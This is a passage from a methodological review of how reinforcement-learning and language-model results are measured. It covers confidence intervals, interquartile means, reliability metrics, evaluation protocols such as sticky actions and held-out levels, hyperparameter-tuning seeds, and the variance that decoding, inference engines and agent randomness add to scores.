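Colas and colleagues want researchers to test for significance, but Agarwal and colleagues advise against it because readers tend to take "not significant" to mean "no difference". In the Atari data, for example, SPR's advantage over DER was not significant with 5 to 15 runs, but more runs showed that it was real. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, since a 95% interval for the difference that excludes zero amounts to a significant result at the 5% level. The interval also shows how large or small the difference could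 be. With five runs per game, the interval for SPR's lead over DrQ ran from −0.09 to 0.18, so the data were consistent with anything from a small loss to a large gain.

In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) likewise prefer an interval for the difference. Many papers instead show a separate interval for each method, and readers check whether the intervals overlap, which is too strict a test. Two 95% intervals of equal width separate only when the means differ by 3.9 times the standard error of a single mean, but a difference of 2.8 times is enough for significance. Patterson and colleagues also advise against error bars of one standard error, which can make results look too precise. With ten runs, a 95% interval is more than twice as wide.

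Their guide also recommends pairing runs. Both methods train with the same environment seed, so an unusually hard start affects both, and the analysis uses the difference within each pair. If the correlation between paired scores is $\rho$, the required number of runs is multiplied by $1 - \rho$, so a correlation of 0.5 would halve it. But the gain may be small with deep networks. Bjorck and colleagues found hardly any correlation between runs that shared their initial weights and first experience, and Agarwal and colleagues found little between two sets of 100 DER runs with identical seeds. Pairing requires no extra computation, but researchers should measure the correlation before they reduce the number of runs.

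### Profiles and the probability of improvement

A *performance profile* shows the whole distribution of scores. For each score $\tau$, it plots the share of runs that scored above $\tau$. Of the eight scores in the earlier example, 75% are above 0.3, 37.5% are above 0.5 and 12.5% are above 1. The median is where the curve crosses 50%, and if no score is negative, the area under the curve is the mean.

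If one method's curve is higher everywhere, that method is better by any measure that rewards higher scores, but the curves usually cross. In the full-length Atari benchmark, for example, the curve for the method IQN is above that of another method, Rainbow, at scores more than twice the human score and below it at lower scores. The ranking then depends on the summary used, and a profile lets readers see why.

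The *probability of improvement* is the chance that a run of method X beats a run of method Y on a randomly chosen task. For each task, one compares every run of X with every run of Y and counts a tie as half a win. If X's runs on a task score 3, 5 and 6 and Y's score 2, 4 and 5, X wins 6.5 of the nine comparisons, or 72%. Averaging these percentages over all tasks gives the probability of improvement.

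Agarwal and colleagues applied this measure to pairs of methods on Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games with randomly generated levels. In each pair, one method was claimed to improve on the other. For several pairs the probability of improvement was only 50% to 70%, and for one, UCB-DrAC against PLR, it was 40% to 50%.

A probability of improvement of 60% means that X wins 60% of the comparisons between runs, not that one can be only 60% confident that X is better on average. With enough runs, one could be almost certain of an advantage this small. Even a difference of one standard deviation gives a probability of only 76% when scores are normally distributed. The measure also ignores the size of each win, so a method that scores 1% higher in every comparison gets the same 100% as one that scores twice as high.

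On six simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, Agarwal and colleagues found that most of the published methods did not consistently outrank the methods they had been reported to beat, and many of their confidence intervals overlapped heavily. They conclude that many of the reported improvements came from chance.

### Reliability during and after training

Two methods with the same average can differ in how dependable they are. Chan and colleagues proposed measuring this directly, with separate metrics for the training process and for the finished policy. For each they measure the ordinary spread and the risk of especially bad outcomes:

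| Where results vary | Spread | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over time within a run | Interquartile range of the changes between successive evaluations | Average of the worst single changes, and of the worst drops from an earlier peak |
| Between runs | Interquartile range across runs at the same stage of training | Average final performance of the worst runs |
| Between episodes of a finished policy | Interquartile range of the returns | Average return of the worst episodes |

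The *interquartile range* is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. For risk, they borrow a measure from finance called *conditional value at risk*:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[X \mid X \le \text{VaR}_\alpha(X)\right]$$

$\text{VaR}_\alpha$ is the score that separates the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes from the rest, and CVaR is the average of that worst share. With $\alpha$ at 25%, the CVaR of the eight example scores is 0.15, the average of the two low scores that the IQM leaves out (0.1 and 0.2).

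*Drawdown*, the drop from an earlier peak, reveals slow declines. Suppose successive evaluations of a run give 10, 30, 50, 40, 35 and 60. The largest drop between consecutive evaluations is 10 points, but by the fifth evaluation the policy is 15 points below its earlier peak of 50.

Chan and colleagues compared five algorithms on simulated control tasks, with 30 runs of each algorithm on each task. SAC and TD3 had the best median performance and were about equal. SAC was more reliable than TD3 on every reliability metric measured during training, which a table of medians would not show. Yet the finished policies of both ranked rather low for consistency between episodes, so an algorithm that trains reliably does not necessarily produce a consistent policy. In a second comparison, on 60 Atari games, Rainbow had a higher median than IQN but did worse on many of the reliability metrics. The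 Atari data are weaker evidence about rare failures because there were only five runs per game, so the worst 20% is a single run.

### When the rare failure matters most

The IQM resists outliers by excluding them, but sometimes the outliers are what a user most needs to know about. If the two lowest of the eight example scores, 0.1 and 0.2, both fell to −5, the mean would drop from 0.9 to about −0.4, while the IQM would stay at 0.5. Patterson and colleagues observed disastrous runs of this kind with deep Q-learning in nearly every simple environment they tried. In a moon-landing task, some agents flew off into space, and in a task with a cliff, a few learned to jump off it immediately.

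They accept the IQM for collections of games, where it limits the influence of games that are trivially easy or practically impossible. They are more critical of using it across runs on one task, where it discards the algorithm's own failures. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses it across runs. The study added six seeds per method to its original three, which made its comparisons more reliable, but for each environment it drops the two best and two worst of the nine runs. A method could therefore fail completely in two runs and still have the same IQM as one that never failed.

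Rare failures also make confidence intervals less reliable. On PuddleWorld, a small navigation task, about 5% of Patterson and colleagues' deep Q-learning runs did very badly. A sample of ten runs has a 60% chance of including none of these failures, which makes the algorithm look better and more consistent than it is. In one such sample, four of the intervals the researchers calculated missed the true mean. A more cautious type of interval included it, but was so wide that separating two algorithms took as many as 1,000 runs, compared with 30 using the bootstrap.

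Patterson and colleagues found about 20 runs sufficient for accurate bootstrap intervals in this case, and 30 for a good estimate of the mean. More generally, they advise that five runs are almost never enough for a strong claim, and that even 30 can be too few when the scores are heavily skewed. No formula can recover a failure that is absent from the data, and 20 runs have a 36% chance of missing a failure that occurs in 5% of runs. It takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing such a failure at least once.

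A confidence interval for the mean describes the average of many runs, so it is the wrong summary for someone who will train only one model. With enough runs it becomes very narrow, however much the individual runs differ. Patterson and colleagues suggest a *tolerance interval* instead, a range that contains, say, 90% of all future runs with 95% confidence. Because individual runs vary, this interval does not shrink to nothing as the number of runs grows. Without assumptions about the shape of the distribution, it takes at least 46 runs before the range from the lowest to the highest score is a tolerance interval at those levels.

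When each run either succeeds or fails, researchers can estimate the success rate directly. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) trained every variant of its method with the same 50 seeds and calculated an interval for the probability that a new seed would succeed. When all 50 runs succeeded, the interval ran from 92.9% to 100%, so that result was still compatible with a failure rate of 7%.

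## Which evaluation protocols did the field propose before language models?

A precise score can still measure the wrong thing. For example, an agent that has memorised one game may get the same high score every time it plays. Researchers therefore also proposed evaluation protocols, which are rules about what to train on, test on and report.

### Memorised button presses

Most Atari research uses the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), a program that runs about 60 games written for the Atari 2600 console. The console had no source of randomness and each game starts in the same state, so the same actions always lead to the same result. An agent can therefore score well by repeating one good sequence of actions without looking at the screen. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues demonstrated this in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) with an algorithm called the Brute, which stores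 every sequence it has tried, follows the best one so far and occasionally tries a random change. In an earlier test, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

Their remedy is *sticky actions*. At every frame, there is a probability $\varsigma$ that the game ignores the agent's choice $a$ and repeats the action it executed last:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

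Machado and colleagues set $\varsigma$ to 0.25. The chance of exactly $k$ repeats before a new action takes effect is $\varsigma^k(1-\varsigma)$ (the paper prints the two probabilities the wrong way round). So 75% of new actions take effect at once, 19% are one frame late, and longer delays are rare. An agent that responds to the screen can adjust, but a memorised sequence soon stops fitting the game. The following scores come from agents trained for 50 million frames, with and without sticky actions:

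| | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In the deterministic games, the Brute beat deep Q-learning (DQN) on Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, the Brute lost at least 90% of its score on both games, while DQN's scores changed by at most 11%. Machado and colleagues wanted a change that would not hurt agents that had learned to react, but a third method, Sarsa with hand-designed visual features, lost up to 19%.

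Earlier fixes were weaker. Many researchers started each episode with a random number of idle frames, but the game remains deterministic after that, and algorithms like the Brute still do well. Replacing some actions with random ones disrupts memorised sequences, but it can also ruin good play in a game like Q\*bert, where the player loses a life after a single wrong jump.

### Scores at fixed points of training

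Machado and colleagues also objected to reporting an agent's best score from any point in training. On the game Centipede, Sarsa reached a high score early and then collapsed. A table of best scores would hide the collapse, and so would the area under the learning curve, because the early high scores raise the average. They recommend reporting the average score over the last 100 training episodes before each of four points in training, at 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames. A method that has collapsed by one of these points then scores badly there. Researchers with little computing power can stop at 10 million frames and still compare their results with published ones, without running the full 200 million frames, which amount to 38 days of play.

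They count frames instead of episodes because episodes often get longer as an agent improves. With a fixed number of episodes, a method that learns early would get more training data than other methods.

Researchers have followed these rules unevenly. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) lists Atari experiments of 0.4, 4, 40, 100 and 200 million frames, and notes that the length can change which algorithm ranks first. Machado and colleagues also proposed that a training episode should end only when the game is over, not when the player loses a life. Castro found that two widely used libraries, Dopamine and Gymnasium, follow this rule by default, while CleanRL and StableBaselines3 end the episode when a life is lost. This choice can have a large effect on scores, so researchers who keep the default settings of different libraries may get results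 that are not comparable.

### Levels the agent has not seen

Sticky actions make an agent react, but researchers still train and test it on the same game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes this practice as customary on the most common benchmarks. The equivalent in supervised learning would be testing a model on its training examples.

One solution is to generate levels with a program, which can produce as many new ones as a test requires. *Obstacle Tower* (2019), a benchmark set in a generated tower, recommends training on 100 versions of the tower and testing on five others. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a benchmark of games with generated levels. An agent trains on 500 levels of a game, or 200 in an easier version, and is tested on levels drawn from the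 full range the generator can produce. The games are deterministic, as on Atari, but a memorised sequence of actions is useless on a new level.

Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels to measure the gap between training and test performance. With small sets, the agents did much better on the training levels than on new ones in almost every game. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, larger training sets also improved scores on the training levels themselves, the reverse of the usual pattern in supervised learning. Cobbe and colleagues think the variety of levels works like a curriculum, with skills learned on some levels helping on others.

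A second experiment imitated Atari more closely. The agents always played the levels in the same order and advanced only after completing the current one. In most games they became competent at the first several levels, and their learning curves suggested steady progress. When Cobbe and colleagues shuffled the levels, almost nothing the agents had learned carried over.

Both scores are necessary because the gap between them is also small when an agent does badly on both sets, as happened in some games. The test covers only new levels of a familiar game, so a good result does not show that the agent could learn or play a different one.

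Researchers seem to have adopted this split more readily than the rules for Atari. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a Procgen competition hosted by the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2020. *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) called training on 200 levels "common practice". It also used sticky actions on Atari. These examples do not show what share of papers followed either protocol.

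### Researchers can overfit too

An agent's designers usually see the test levels, even if the agent never does. They repeatedly adjust settings and check the score until the algorithm suits that particular benchmark. Whiteson and colleagues described this problem in a 2011 paper, which Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) discuss in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*. In Whiteson's definition, an algorithm has overfitted an environment if it does well there but poorly across the range of environments it is meant for.

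The proposed remedy is to define that range first and draw two separate samples from it. For the cart-pole task, the range might include poles of different lengths and carts of different weights. Researchers would tune their algorithm on one sample, then measure its performance on the other.

The ALE paper proposed a similar rule for Atari, which was to choose the settings on a few training games and then run the algorithm on the rest. Machado and colleagues endorsed the rule but found that others applied it inconsistently, with some researchers choosing settings using all the games and others tuning them separately for each game. By 2025, according to Castro, the split had become less common, and papers usually tuned and tested on the same games. Many also used only a subset of the games. Castro compared DQN with Rainbow on several subsets, using five seeds per game, and found that the ranking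 could change dramatically depending on the subset.

### Separate seeds for tuning and testing

These settings are *hyperparameters*, such as the learning rate, which researchers choose before training. Choosing them by trial inflates the winning score, as Agarwal and colleagues showed with their dummy setting. Patterson and colleagues point out that the maximum of a noisy quantity is hard to estimate. They add that cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back a different part of the data for testing, is a standard way to choose settings in supervised learning, but that it is not obvious how to apply it in reinforcement learning.

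Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, therefore recommend choosing the settings with one group of seeds and reporting results from another. They tested how much this matters by tuning PPO automatically on Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a two-part pendulum. One tuning method was random search. The other, DEHB, tries many settings in short runs and continues only with the most promising. In these results, lower is better:

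| Seeds used for tuning | DEHB, tuning seeds | DEHB, new seeds | Random search, tuning seeds | Random search, new seeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 71 | 341 | 78 | 137 |
| 3 | 76 | 381 | 88 | 99 |
| 5 | 79 | 465 | 89 | 117 |
| 10 | 156 | 465 | 108 | 100 |

DEHB looked better than random search when both used one, three or five tuning seeds, but did far worse on new seeds. A paper that reported a new method on its tuning seeds and the baseline on new ones could therefore show a large but false advantage. Luck with seeds probably doesn't fully explain DEHB's results, because averaging over more tuning seeds should have narrowed the gap between tuning seeds and new seeds, but the gap was no smaller with ten tuning seeds than with one. For random search, the gap had disappeared at ten.

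Eimer and colleagues also recommend tuning every method in a comparison, including the baselines, with the same budget and over the same range of settings. One published Procgen method in their experiments had been tuned with 810 training runs, while their automatic tools used 16 or 64 and often did as well or better. They found that papers rarely reported which seeds were used for tuning, so readers usually cannot check whether the comparison was fair.

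### Counting the effort of tuning

Equal budgets make a comparison fairer, but the final score still does not reflect how much tuning an algorithm needs. In *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020) give the extreme example of an algorithm that treats every weight of its policy as a hyperparameter. All the learning would then happen during tuning, and the tuned algorithm would be optimal from its first episode. If researchers reported only the score after tuning, it would appear to be the best algorithm so far.

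Their solution is to evaluate only *complete* algorithms, which need no input beyond basic facts about the environment, such as the number of possible actions. An algorithm with hyperparameters must include a rule for setting them. Jordan and colleagues drew the values at random from fixed ranges at the start of each run. An algorithm that works only after careful tuning therefore gets a lower average score than one that works with most settings.

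They compared 11 algorithms on 15 small environments, with 10,000 runs for each pair, or 1.65 million runs in total. They put scores from different environments on a common scale by converting each one into a percentile among the runs of a reference algorithm. To weight the environments and reference algorithms, they used a two-player game in which one player picks an algorithm and the other picks the environment and reference that make it look worst. This prevents an algorithm from winning just because the benchmark contains many tasks that suit it.

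Two algorithms that adjust their own learning rate, Sarsa-Parl2 and Q-Parl2, scored highest, at 0.46 and 0.44, and PPO scored lowest, at 0.05. Yet all 11 algorithms performed almost optimally with good settings, so the differences came mainly from how often they failed with other settings. The ranking depends on the ranges from which the settings were drawn, and a narrower range around PPO's usual values might have moved it up. The experiment also gives little information about PPO with large neural networks, because it used simple linear functions. Even with 10,000 runs, only the top two were reliably better than the rest, and the other nine could have been in any order.

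### A full protocol for teams of agents

Gorsane and colleagues examined 75 papers from 2016 to 2022 on cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents share a reward and learn to work together. The most popular benchmark was the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), in which a team fights small battles on various maps. Papers reported very different results for the same algorithm, QMIX, on the same map. Different game versions and training lengths caused some of the variation, but some remained when both were the same.

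Many papers also used only a few of the 23 maps. Gorsane and colleagues showed the danger with data published by SMAC's creators. On all 14 maps in the data, QMIX was better than an older method, VDN. On a typical selection of two easy, two medium and two hard maps, the two performed equally well and VDN learned faster. An author could therefore reach either conclusion from the same runs by choosing different maps.

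Their protocol combines rules from earlier work with default values:

| Rule | Failure it answers |
| --- | --- |
| Ten training runs per method and task | Most papers used few runs, with no common standard |
| 2 million training steps, or 20 million for on-policy methods | Papers compared agents with different amounts of training |
| 32 test episodes every 10,000 steps | Many papers left out how often or how long they tested |
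| A fixed set of tasks, chosen by the benchmark's designers | Authors could select the maps that favoured their method |
| The same tuning budget for every method | Baselines could be poorly tuned |
| IQM with bootstrap intervals | A third of papers gave no measure of uncertainty |
| Publication of all settings, code and raw results | Nobody could explain the differences between papers |

The protocol contradicts Machado and colleagues on one point, because its main comparison takes the best policy found during training and tests it again over 320 new episodes. Retesting removes much of the luck from the score but does not show whether training was stable. This rule suits someone who will save and use the best policy, while Machado's suits someone who wants an agent that keeps learning. The protocol also rescales the results on each task so that the lowest and highest among the compared methods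 become 0 and 1. Adding one very good or very bad method therefore changes the other methods' scores, which makes them harder to compare between papers.

A follow-up by Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues (2023), *How much can change in a year?*, covered 29 papers published between April and December 2022. The share that reported the number of evaluation runs fell from 75% in 2021 to 63%. The protocol appeared only in September 2022, when many of these papers were probably already finished, so the drop does not show that researchers rejected it. Singh and colleagues also report that SMAC's creators had found its battles so predictable that agents could win by memorising what to do at each time step. Machado and colleagues had described the same problem on Atari five years earlier. A second version of SMAC adds randomness.

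### Is rigorous benchmarking affordable?

In 2020, Jordan's team recommended 1,000 to 10,000 runs per algorithm and environment, and considered this manageable for small tasks and fast code. In *Position* (2024), Jordan, White and colleagues argued that rigorous benchmarking usually takes too much computation. They ran eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 simple environments, treated the results as ground truth, and then drew small samples to see what a normal study would have found. Bootstrap intervals became reliable at 10, 50 or 100 runs, depending on how the team weighted the environments. Where 10 runs were enough, the intervals were too wide to separate the algorithms. The team recommended at least 100 runs, and found that identifying the best algorithm could take 1,000 or more unless one was clearly ahead everywhere.

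This is much stricter than the ten runs per game that Agarwal and colleagues found adequate on Atari, but the two teams had different requirements. Jordan's team required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be correct at the same time, and used the mean, which is more sensitive to extreme runs than the IQM. A researcher who only wants to know whether one method beats another may need far fewer runs.

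They also argue that a benchmark can show that an algorithm did well but not why, so they want researchers to do more *scientific testing*, meaning controlled experiments on how an algorithm works. In their example, an agent explores a small grid of four rooms with a modest reward nearby and a larger one further away. They tested whether exploration methods improve the agent's behaviour everywhere or only in the places it often visits. Methods that start episodes in rarely visited places improved it over a larger area. No method came close to the best possible behaviour across the whole grid, which surprised the researchers and gave them a new question to study. Of 144 experimental papers at the 2022 NeurIPS conference, 131 contained benchmarks and 51 contained scientific testing.

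Castro supports the call for scientific testing but defends the use of established benchmarks for it. Professional designers made the Atari games for people to enjoy, so the games are varied and RL researchers did not shape them to suit their methods. Castro recommends looking at results game by game and asking what the games with improvements have in common, instead of concentrating on the average. *Can we hop in general?* (2024), a discussion of the Hopper task, argues that researchers still have not properly worked out what their benchmarks represent, a problem that more runs cannot solve.

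Some of the computation is avoidable. *Open RL Benchmark* (2024) is a shared collection of recorded experiments that can save researchers from rerunning every baseline. Singh and colleagues point to simulators that run entirely on graphics processors and make training much faster. Neither helps much when a single run of the new method requires a lot of computation.

For that situation, Jordan and colleagues suggest asking questions that one run can answer. Researchers could pause training and save its state, briefly switch to a different exploration method, measure the effect, and return to the saved state to try another. This would show how each method affects learning at that stage of that run, but not how often a complete run would succeed.

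## What adds noise when the trained agent is a language model?

Training a language model once can occupy hundreds of processors for days, so researchers seldom repeat it. Testing the finished model again takes much less computation, and many papers report an average over 16, 32 or 64 answers to each question. All of these answers come from one checkpoint, so the average doesn't show how a second training run would have turned out, even though it can look like the result of many experiments.

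Three sources of randomness affect a trained language model's score. *Training-seed variance* is how much scores vary between final models whose training differed only in the random seed. *Decoding variance* is how much one checkpoint's score varies when it answers the same questions repeatedly with random sampling. *Question-sampling error* arises because a benchmark holds only a small sample of the questions researchers care about, and a different sample might have produced a higher or lower score.

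Suppose a method produces $R$ models from different seeds, and each model answers $N$ questions $k$ times. Let $p$ be the chance of a correct answer to a given question. If the answers are independent, the variance of the average score is roughly

$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{train}}}{R} + \frac{\text{Var}(p)}{N} + \frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{R\,N\,k}$$

The first term is training-seed variance, which shrinks only with more training runs. The second is question-sampling error, which shrinks only with more questions. The last is decoding variance, which shrinks as more answers are sampled per question. An evaluation with one training run and 64 answers per question therefore has almost no decoding variance, but sampling those answers does not reduce the other terms.

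### Asking the same model again

To measure decoding variance, Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH-500, changing only the seed for sampling tokens. They describe the standard deviations as 5 to 15 percentage points, but these figures are probably the differences between the best and worst results. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, and if the answers are independent, the standard deviation cannot exceed 9.1 points, the value for a model with an even chance on every question. The highest standard deviation for AIME 2024 in their results table is 8.9. Twenty draws from a bell curve span about 3.7 standard deviations on average, so a range of 15 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4.

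That is still a lot of noise if you test a model only once. Averaging over repeated decodings reduces it quickly, and the team recommends at least ten on small benchmarks.

One of their models, R1-Distill-1.5B, shows how much uncertainty remains after that. DeepSeek trained this small model on reasoning examples from a larger one. Over ten decodings it averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so the variance of one decoding's score is 0.048², or 0.0023. This equals the average of $p(1-p)$ divided by the number of questions, 30, so that average is about 0.07.

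If the model had the same 28.7% chance on every question, the average would be 0.287 × 0.713, or 0.205. The real value, 0.07, is much lower because the model almost always solves some questions and almost never solves others. The difference, about 0.135, is the variance of $p$ across questions. Dividing it by 30 and taking the square root gives a question-sampling error of 6.7 points.

| Decodings averaged | Decoding error | Question-sampling error | Both together |
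| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.8 | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| 64 | 0.6 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

Even with unlimited decodings, a 95% interval for the model's ability on questions of this kind would extend about 13 points to either side. Ten decodings give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, but the conclusion does not depend much on it. Across R1-Distill-1.5B and the nine models trained from it in the same table, the standard deviation is typically 5.4 points, and using that value would lower the estimated question-sampling error only to 6.2 points.

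The same model scored 22.3% on AIME 2025, 6.4 points lower. The difference between scores on two independent sets of 30 questions has a standard error of 9.5 points, so this drop alone is no evidence that the newer questions are harder. On MATH-500, the model scored 84.9% with a decoding spread of 0.3 points. The question-sampling error is about 1.6 points, five times as large, and an error bar based on repeated decoding does not include it.

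This matters because papers usually present a benchmark score as evidence of mathematical ability. It would not matter to someone who wanted to know only how the model does on the benchmark's exact questions.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

Most papers compare one model with another, and much of the question-sampling error cancels when both models answer the same questions. Suppose one model solves four questions 0%, 10%, 80% and 100% of the time, and a second solves them 10%, 20%, 90% and 100% of the time. Each model's success rate varies widely between questions, but the differences between the models are 10, 10, 10 and 0 points, which vary little. A sample that happened to contain more easy questions would raise both scores and leave the gap almost unchanged.

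If the two models' success rates have equal variance across questions and a correlation of $\rho$, the question-sampling error of the difference is $\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$ times that of a single score. For two AIME scores, this error is 9.5 points if the scores are treated as uncorrelated. It falls to 3.0 points with a correlation of 0.9, which is plausible for a model and its further-trained version. With ten decodings of each model, decoding noise is 2.1 points, which brings the combined error to 3.7 points. A gain of less than about 7 points would still not be significant on 30 questions.

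Pairing by question works better than pairing training runs by seed, because a hard question tends to be hard for both models. But it requires each model's success rate on each question, which readers cannot calculate from a paper that publishes only the two averages.

### Settings of the test

The same checkpoint's score also changes with the sampling settings. Hochlehnert's team varied the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and some models' average accuracy changed by up to 15 points. Higher temperatures gave better peak accuracy but less stable scores. Varying top-p from 0 to 1 changed the averages by up to 8 points, and higher values usually improved accuracy without making the scores less stable.

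They recommend finding the best settings for each model and then keeping them fixed across benchmarks. This is safe only if the search and the test use different questions. Suppose 11 temperatures are equally good for R1-Distill-1.5B, and a researcher averages the AIME scores from ten decodings at each. The highest of the 11 averages will then exceed the model's true score by about 2.4 points.

A limit on response length can lower scores by cutting off a solution before the final answer. Accuracy fell as the limit became tighter, especially on problems that need long solutions. The prompt also affects scores. Models did best when the prompt included an instruction written for mathematics and used the *chat template*, the fixed markers that a model learned to expect around a user's message. Leaving out the template lowered the scores of models trained to follow instructions, although Hochlehnert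 and colleagues note that some base models may do better without one.

They also ran the same tests on five computing clusters with different GPUs and memory. AIME 2024 scores differed by up to 8 points for one 1.5-billion-parameter model and up to 6 points for a 7-billion-parameter model. Part of this is probably decoding noise. If each score was an average of ten decodings, as elsewhere in the study, the highest and lowest of five scores would typically differ by 3.5 to 4.5 points even on identical hardware.

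There is less evidence about evaluation frameworks, the programs that present the questions and grade the answers. The model R1-Distill-1.5B scored 26.6% with each of two frameworks, but S1.1-7B scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other. Each score is an average of only three decodings, so chance could also explain that gap.

### The program that generates the text

An *inference engine*, or backend, is the program that loads a model's weights and generates its responses. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared five popular engines with a reference, Hugging Face's Transformers library. They kept the weights, prompts, hardware and numerical precision the same and set the temperature to 0. They tested five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on four benchmarks and ran each combination with 12 seeds.

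The largest gap was 16.6 points. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model solved 78.5% of GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, with the reference library and 61.9% with an engine called Ollama. Most of this gap came from hidden defaults. Ollama added an extra start marker to the prompt even when set to leave the prompt unchanged, and removing the marker raised the score by 7.4 points. Ollama also penalised repeated words by default, which is harmful in mathematics because solutions must repeat numbers and symbols. Turning off the penalty raised the score by 11.7 points. The two gains add up to more than the gap, so they evidently overlap.

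Smaller differences remained after these corrections. Engines save time by storing and rearranging parts of the computation, and the resulting rounding differences occasionally change which token is most likely. One engine, LMDeploy, chose arbitrarily between tokens with exactly equal scores. Such effects seem to matter more when a benchmark has fewer questions. On GSM8K, the three engines in which Pape and colleagues found no changes to this model's prompt or penalties scored within 0.3 points of the reference. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, those three engines and the reference ranged from 31.3% to 33.8%, a difference of five questions.

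Repeating the test does not reveal any of this. In most of the combinations, all 12 seeds gave the same accuracy because the program repeats its choices at temperature 0. The standard deviation was therefore zero, even where the engine's score was 16 points too low.

The choice of engine rarely changed how the models ranked, because most of their scores were far apart. The ranking matched the reference in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark. The risk of a wrong ranking is greater when a paper tests its own model with one engine and copies the baseline's score from a paper that used another. Readers often cannot check whether the engines differed. Among 2,257 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 that ran language models locally and released no code, only 36% named the engine. Pape's team recommends naming the engine, with its version and settings, and publishing the score for each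 question so that others can make paired comparisons.

### Agents that take many steps

Language models increasingly work as *agents*, which run commands, read the results and decide what to do next. A small difference early on can change everything that follows. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested agents on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems to fix. The experiment combined three models, two *scaffolds* (the programs that give a model its tools) and two temperatures. Each of the 12 combinations attempted the whole benchmark ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total.

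The best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, depending on the combination, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points. An improvement of two or three points between single passes over the benchmark could therefore be luck. Bjarnason and colleagues use the usual power calculation to estimate that, at the median spread, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 passes per agent and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. Because these passes all test the same checkpoints, nine of them could show that one trained agent is better than another, but not that the training method would produce a better agent again.

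Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the noise, and with one model and scaffold the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. It also changed what the test measured, as the success rate of DeepSWE-preview, a coding model trained by reinforcement learning, fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Pape's engines mostly gave identical outputs at temperature 0, but they processed one question at a time. Engines in normal use process requests in varying batches, which alters the rounding, and an agent's tools can behave differently from one attempt to the next.

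In one example at temperature 0, two attempts to change the Django web framework began with the same 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first attempt, the agent searched a single file and later put the new code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

An average success rate doesn't show how often this happens. With one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of the tasks per attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. The last figure matters most to a user who needs the agent to work every time.

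*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) found similar instability in other tasks, including science problems, programming and questions that require combining several facts. It repeated every test 30 times, for 12 models and for ten strategies of using one model, such as searching through several lines of reasoning. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, the best strategy beat its nearest rival in 77% of comparisons between single tests, and the best model beat its rival in 88%. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, averaging ten tests of each strategy would raise the 77% to about 99%, so removing this kind of uncertainty takes fairly little extra testing.

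Potatmitis and colleagues' breakdown of the variance also supports the AIME calculation's assumption that answers are independent. Whether a whole test went well or badly explained only about 1% of the variation in individual scores. About a quarter of the variation remained after they accounted for the task, the question, the system and the number of tokens used. That remainder must come largely from the same system doing well on a question in one test and badly in the next. This luck is mostly independent from question to question, so it averages out over a large benchmark.

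### Training the model again

Measuring training-seed variance requires repeating the training, and three studies from 2026 that did so give very different pictures.

The noisiest result comes from Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. They taught a 36-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek by supervised fine-tuning, not by RL. The model is a *mixture of experts*, which uses only about 4 billion of its parameters for any one token. They trained it with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and adjusts small added matrices. The seed set the starting values of these matrices and the order of the examples. Three runs took the same test of 1,000 questions at temperature 0:

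| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

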